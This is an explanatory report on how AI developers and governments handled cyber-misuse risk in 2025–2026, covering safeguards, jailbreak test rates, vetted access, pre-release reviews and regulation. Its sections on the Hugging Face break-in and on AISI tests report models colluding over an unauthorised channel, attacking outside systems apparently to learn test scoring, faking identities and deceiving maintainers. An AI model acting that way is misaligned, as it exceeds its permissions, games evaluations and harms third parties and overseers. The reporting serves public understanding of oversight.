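Suppose a stranger asks a hosted model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Access controls may already prevent that account from using the model for this. If they don't, the model may refuse because of its training, or a classifier may block the answer. If both fail, the provider may later connect the request with others from the same account through monitoring, and can close the account. Developers can use tests before release to judge how strong these safeguards have to be.

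The available figures show that these layers have improved but still fail sometimes. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, 86 per cent of artificial attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded against a model without classifiers, compared with 4.4 per cent against one with them. The classifiers also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24 per cent.

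OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of the requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent.

If Astra answers 8.5 per cent of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated tries can still help an attacker, so providers also watch accounts. Ten forbidden requests from one account are easier to recognise than one. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and has extended its monitoring of those users to catch misuse spread over several conversations.

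Outside testers have also found that safeguards are getting harder to bypass. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its experts needed about ten minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with another model released six months later.

Each developer builds its own tests, so Anthropic's 4.4 per cent and OpenAI's 8.5 per cent do not show whose safeguards are better. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, called the whole field "nascent". Evidence from real use is mixed. Anthropic found no hackers using its most heavily protected models in 2026, but found that researchers linked to hostile states routinely got around its access controls.

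### February 2026: OpenAI starts vetting defenders

A safeguard that blocks every request to find flaws in code also slows down the programmers who fix them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) proposed judging the user as well as the request.

The programme began on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. Anyone could use it, but automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sometimes interrupted honest security work. Users whose identity OpenAI had verified could do more of this work without interruption. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. Even trusted users could not use the models to steal data, make or spread malicious software, or test systems destructively or without permission.

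OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders and looked for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It wanted to move quickly because it expected many models with similar abilities to appear soon, some with open weights.

Identity checks cannot prevent all misuse. A real security consultant may be dishonest or lose control of an account, as happened to the Claude customers whose keys hackers stole. The checks still deter some misuse, because police can more easily find a person who has given a real name.

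### April 2026: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to have such abilities before long, and it wanted defenders to prepare before then.

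The first partners in this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several security companies, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations. OpenAI let individual defenders apply and prove their identity, whereas Anthropic mainly chose organisations whose software many people depend on.

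Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so withholding it also denied the public its uses outside security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison still thought the restriction justified and accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

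If Schneier is right that attackers could already get similar help elsewhere, withholding Mythos achieved less than Anthropic hoped. But AISI's tests and the later alarm about GLM-5.3 suggest that the best closed models were better at hacking than the open models attackers could download. This evidence does not establish how Mythos compared with other closed models that April.

### Many flaws found, few repaired

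Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Repairs were much slower. According to the website Mostly Serious, Anthropic said when it announced the model in April that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found. After Anthropic's May update, Schneier wrote that "almost none" had been patched. He also complained that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without releasing the details.

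A low figure in the first weeks was to be expected, because people have to confirm each flaw before they write and test a repair. Finders normally keep a flaw secret until it is repaired. That would explain some of the missing details, but not why outsiders were shown so little about the flaws that had been repaired.

Anthropic acknowledged in May that progress, which had once depended on finding flaws, now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which announced wider access in June, the company promised to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

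A head start protects only people whose software has been repaired. If defenders found 2,000 flaws a month and repaired 500, to use invented numbers, 7,500 of the 10,000 known flaws would still be open when attackers got a comparable model five months later. Doubling the rate of repair would close another 2,500, whereas a model that found flaws twice as fast would only add to the list of open flaws.

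Defenders used part of the five months before GLM-5.3 gave attackers similar abilities, as software makers issued fixes at record rates. The best measure of whether the delay worked would be how many of the flaws found with Mythos were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 appeared, but the public figures do not include that number.

### Spring 2026: models that refuse less

OpenAI meanwhile built special versions of its models for vetted defenders, first GPT-5.4-Cyber and then GPT-5.5-Cyber. The second was not meant to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of 7 May:

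| Version | Who could use it | What it would do with a publicly known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | Help find and update affected software, but refuse to write an attack |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Write a demonstration attack to test a repair, but refuse to run it on a live outside system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure | Run the attack against a live system that the user is authorised to test |

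OpenAI recommended the middle level for most security work. Its classifiers blocked fewer requests from users at this level but still blocked those that involved stealing credentials, spreading malware or attacking other people's systems. For the most permissive models, OpenAI required stronger checks on users and monitored accounts more closely. From 1 June, individuals with access to these models also had to protect their accounts with a phishing-resistant login method. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems met this standard.

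The top level relies heavily on vetting because a model asked to test an attack on a live address usually can't verify that the user owns the machine there. OpenAI said it would widen access as it got better at checking who its users were, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission.

### Astra, the first model rated Critical

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised more testing with government agencies and selected safety organisations. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that rating.

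Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

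Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them. In the browser test, opening a single file let Astra run commands on the computer. These results are better evidence for the Critical rating than the benchmark scores, because the threshold requires new attacks on protected systems. It also requires success against "many" such systems, so OpenAI still had to use judgement.

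OpenAI planned to offer Astra generally with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by defenders admitted through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company gave no date for either step on 1 September, but by mid-November it had put an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on general release.

Under Glasswing, Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, so an attacker would have needed stolen access to use it. OpenAI instead let the public use Astra for other work and relied on its safeguards to block dangerous uses. OpenAI's approach benefits more people, but a jailbreak does more damage.

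### What vetting costs

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, especially long ones an agent was carrying out alone. Someone using ChatGPT might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a company had built Astra into its own software, the task would stop.

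Mistaken refusals do the most harm in an emergency. Hospital technicians who find strange code on a server at night may need to know at once what it does, but a model may refuse to analyse it because the code looks equally malicious whoever submits it. Technicians who have not already been vetted can't wait for approval, so they may turn to an open-weight model, which seldom refuses. Strict safeguards on closed models can therefore push defenders as well as attackers towards open ones. Providers could reduce this harm by vetting hospitals and similar organisations before an emergency.

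Vetting also favours some customers over others. There is a good argument for starting with Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because repairs to their software also protect people outside Glasswing. That argument is weaker for JPMorganChase, which could check its own systems with Mythos Preview while most smaller banks could not. The security companies among the partners could also improve products that compete with those of companies Anthropic had not chosen.

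Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 what should qualify an organisation as trustworthy. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided this for themselves. Each company gained publicity and closer ties with large customers from its programme, which is a reason for somebody else to check the restrictions, even if they are sincere. A provider whose model searches other companies' software for flaws may also hold records of unrepaired ones, which would be valuable to spies.

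Nor did vetting keep out the data-labelling contractors who used Mythos Preview in April with a key they were not meant to have.

### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pause

Vetting users does not help if a model attacks someone without being asked to. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had been taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

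The attack showed what the models could do to a real company, and a criminal could use the same ability. It was not itself misuse, because nobody at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI had been using the models internally without the safeguards on its public products, and it later concluded from tests that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed its own work in response to the break-in. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running code in research systems, or using tools there that could reach the internet, until it had made this safer. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned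 reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the monitors indicate that a model has probably broken through an important security barrier, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

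Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's early results, so it is unclear how long it would have paused for the results alone. During the pause, it tested for the behaviour that had caused the break-in. In a simulation with safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

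A pause in training postpones the danger and gives the developer time to prepare its own safeguards. It helps outside defenders less than Glasswing did, because hospitals and software companies can't use the model to look for flaws in the meantime.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Anthropic made a larger announcement on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers had to slow down enough to steer safely, though he still opposed stopping AI development.

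Many readers learned of the essay from reports that ran two decisions together. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, both presented a delay in training as a delay in release. Amodei had announced a delay in training the next generation of models and, separately, a pause in releasing models that were further along. He also described limits on how Anthropic uses new models itself:

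| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | To improve alignment and the security of the weights | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models need | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not stated |
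| Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones | To try out a waiting period | 14 days, as an experiment |

The pause in releases is the step most directly relevant to misuse. Anthropic held back models it could have sold because its classifiers were not good enough, which is what a capability threshold is supposed to achieve. But Anthropic also judges when the classifiers will be good enough, so outsiders cannot easily tell. Models already on sale stayed available, a point that *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) makes about the training delay.

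The delay in training protects against misuse mainly by giving Anthropic time to secure its model weights before it has a more dangerous model that someone could steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. If they stay in that work, the transfers may matter more than the six-week delay.

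Some readers suspected that the pause made little difference. One commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators from METR and other organisations may be able to answer that, because they now work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. Investors were not alarmed, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

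Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate as only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

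The group expected a larger effect from the waiting period, because it applies again to every new model. It estimated that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the coming period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. By the same estimate, that would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei proposed it only for significantly more capable models.

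## 2023–2026: governments ask to test models before release

In November 2026 Anthropic decided for itself how long to withhold its models from release. Since 2023 governments have tried to influence such decisions by testing models before the public can use them. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, several governments and leading AI companies agreed to cooperate on tests before and after release, but the agreement was not legally binding. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, later tested some models together. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

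The United States also had compulsory rules for a time. Under President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, a developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests, but not the model itself. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but by June 2026 his officials were asking for the models themselves.

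### The order of 2 June 2026

Adam Conner, who traces the change to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April, gives a critical account of it in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

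1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
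4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

A further clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The 30 days in the order come before the model's release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long partners may have the model to themselves. If they had it for two weeks, the public could wait 44 days.

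The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model.

The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse may prove as useful as the tests, because Mythos Preview had found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

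Trump planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He reportedly did so after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters only, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." The May draft would have given the government 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final 30 days therefore looks like a political compromise, and the order gives no technical reason for it.

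### Export controls, then a deferred release

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a non-profit suing for the government's documents, says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the department had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

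On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models four days later.

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month and thought it might have to release in stages. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI accepted these terms on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July.

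In its announcement, OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default". In a post quoted by SmarterX, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a required preview period, in which experts look for a model's weaknesses, "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The talks may have improved the model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. Without knowing what OpenAI changed, outsiders cannot tell whether the changes were worth a 13-day delay.

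### A framework that few people have read

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is not classified, but a White House official said of unclassified documents in general that their status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

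On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

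The framework excludes open-weight models. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would probably not have reached those models anyway, since a Chinese company has little reason to show its model to the NSA before release. The exclusion matters more for American developers that publish weights. Testing before release is most valuable for their models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

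Nolan reports that some smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. According to Semafor, companies that were not briefed may also stay away from the review because they know too little about it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

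Twenty-eight organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. In their letter, released by the Washington non-profit ARI (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

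Protect Democracy's lawsuit led to an agreement with the government in September. The administration has since declined to produce key documents about the AI testing framework despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it. A company that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market has good reason to treat an official's request as an order. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer has to do to get approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement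 an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

After reporters wrote that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 8 July 2026).

OpenAI's behaviour partly supports each side. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI dropped a planned open launch at the government's request, while saying publicly that it disliked the arrangement. It also had other reasons to keep the government happy, such as its contract with the Defense Department.

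The clause against licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control law. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no basis in a statute. Export controls do have a statutory basis, but it is less certain whether they cover customers using a model on its developer's servers, since nobody had used them that way before.

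An ordinary licence usually comes with published requirements and a way to appeal. Developers may therefore be worse off now than under an open licensing law. Conner also worries about favouritism, and imagines the government giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the other. With secret rules, voters would have no way to find out that this had happened.

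### The case for the review, and what critics want added

The administration presents its approach as addressing a security problem without burdening industry. The order credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledges that advanced models raise new national security concerns. If agencies and infrastructure operators get a model first, they can look for flaws in their own systems before criminals can use the model. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could not easily get such help on their own.

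Governments also have good reason to classify the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and detailed results might help attackers choose a model. These reasons do not justify classifying the rules for choosing partners, which would be of little use to a hacker.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that the models be assessed by research centres that already work for the government, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The national standards agency, NIST, would publish criteria for trusted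 partners based on what each organisation does.

This would address the main weakness without revealing the tests, and would take some extra time and money. But the assessors would depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the agencies whose judgements they were checking.

CAISI has also been giving the public less information. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order.

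In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky private uses of advanced models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside the company, so a test before public release would have come too late. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, but a company that submits a nearly finished model may already have used it internally for months. A government can also misuse a model privately. If an intelligence agency gets early access for testing, outsiders need some assurance that it will not also use the model for spying.

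### How Europe and Britain do it

The EU mainly makes developers do the testing. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These rules also cover open-weight models.

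A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. The code covers misuse for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for harmful manipulation of people. Companies that sign must send the European Commission a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and must generally bring in outside evaluators.

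The European Commission can demand access to a model to run its own tests, and can make the developer restrict or withdraw it, but does not approve models before release. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Britain's AISI tests models before and after release but has no legal power to demand access or stop a release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues consider Britain's arrangement more institutionalised than America's, although both are officially voluntary.

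| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government agencies | Developers and outside evaluators; the Commission if it chooses | AISI |
| Legal duty | None under the order | Yes, under the AI Act | None |
| Open-weight models | Excluded from the framework | Covered if they pose systemic risk | AISI tests some after publication |
| Power to stop a release | Export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None |

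Europe's published rules help developers prepare and help courts check officials' decisions, but the Commission depends heavily on what developers report about themselves. AISI has less power, but it can contradict a developer with its own test results. It often publishes these results, so other researchers can judge its methods.

### What 30 days can find

Thirty days is long enough for many tests of hacking ability, because a computer can run them day and night. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level 25 days after saying that it could not rule this out. Thirty days can also be long enough for attempts to get around safeguards, since AISI's experts needed seven hours to defeat the stronger of two sets of biological safeguards.

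Tests with people take longer. The laboratory trial of novices ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. A 30-day review could have experts grade written plans, but it would be too short to test whether beginners do better in a laboratory. This is one practical reason to start with hacking, though it leaves the danger that could kill the most people to the companies' own tests.

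Even a long series of tests can miss a rare failure. If testers make 10,000 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A million similar attempts after release could then produce up to about 300 forbidden answers. Attackers also share methods that work rather than choosing them at random, so one trick that the testers missed can account for most of the misuse.

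Another problem is when to start the 30-day review. Testers who examine a nearly finished model see what customers will get. But if they need 20 days to find a serious weakness, the developer has only ten to fix it before the planned release, and the limits on staff access may slow the work. Testing an earlier version would leave more time but might miss abilities that the model gains late in training. Agencies could test an early version for the worst dangers and then check the final one, but to keep the formal review within 30 days, they would have to do the first test before it began.

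Some behaviour appears only when testers give a model more freedom. In July 2026 AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with their hacking classifiers turned off. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive software maintainers there. As in the Hugging Face break-in, nobody had asked the models to do this. US officials had by then spent weeks in discussions about both models, but it is not publicly known whether they had seen similar behaviour.

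The tests also put outsiders at risk. AISI is building stronger network controls and monitoring so that it can stop a model sooner. Agencies that test models in a hurry, or without enough specialists, could cause similar incidents.

### Who loses from delay

The developer loses sales, and defenders who are not among the chosen partners lose time to repair their systems. Suppose that attackers get a comparable open-weight model 150 days after a developer finishes a closed one. If the government takes its full 30 days and the partners then have the model to themselves for 13, as with GPT-5.6, the partners have 120 days to find and repair flaws and everyone else has 107. Small companies, which tend to repair their systems slowly, would mostly have the shorter period.

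The loss is smaller if the open model's developer relies on distilling the closed model, because delaying the public release would then delay the copy too. Defenders outside the group might then keep most of their head start. How much they lose from the delay therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation.

Defenders abroad are in a weaker position. The June directive targeted foreigners, and Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. A hospital in London may run the same software as one in Chicago. If only the Chicago hospital learns of a flaw, attackers can still exploit it in London until a patch is public.

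RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, warned that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. A month's delay alone seems unlikely to do this, since the best open models usually trail by more than a month. Unpredictable delays could do more harm, because a foreign customer who fears losing access on ninety minutes' notice has a reason to choose a model that nobody can switch off.

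### Proposals for a law

Some critics want the present system strengthened. In June, Amodei argued that the order should go further and require tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. Axios expected opponents to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own position (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But Anthropic would have to submit its own models too.

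Government power over training would go further than power over release. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. An enforceable pause in training could prevent a dangerous model from existing, so that nobody could steal it or misuse it inside the company. But a pause would be harder to enforce than a delayed release, because officials would need to know who was training which models, perhaps with the help of chips that report their use.

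In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, wants that oversight to happen where the public can see and question it, instead of inside the national security agencies. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only if the government must disclose the decision, the company can challenge it in court and, perhaps, Congress can overrule it. Those conditions would matter even more for an order to stop training, since a company could lose months of work before a judge heard the case.
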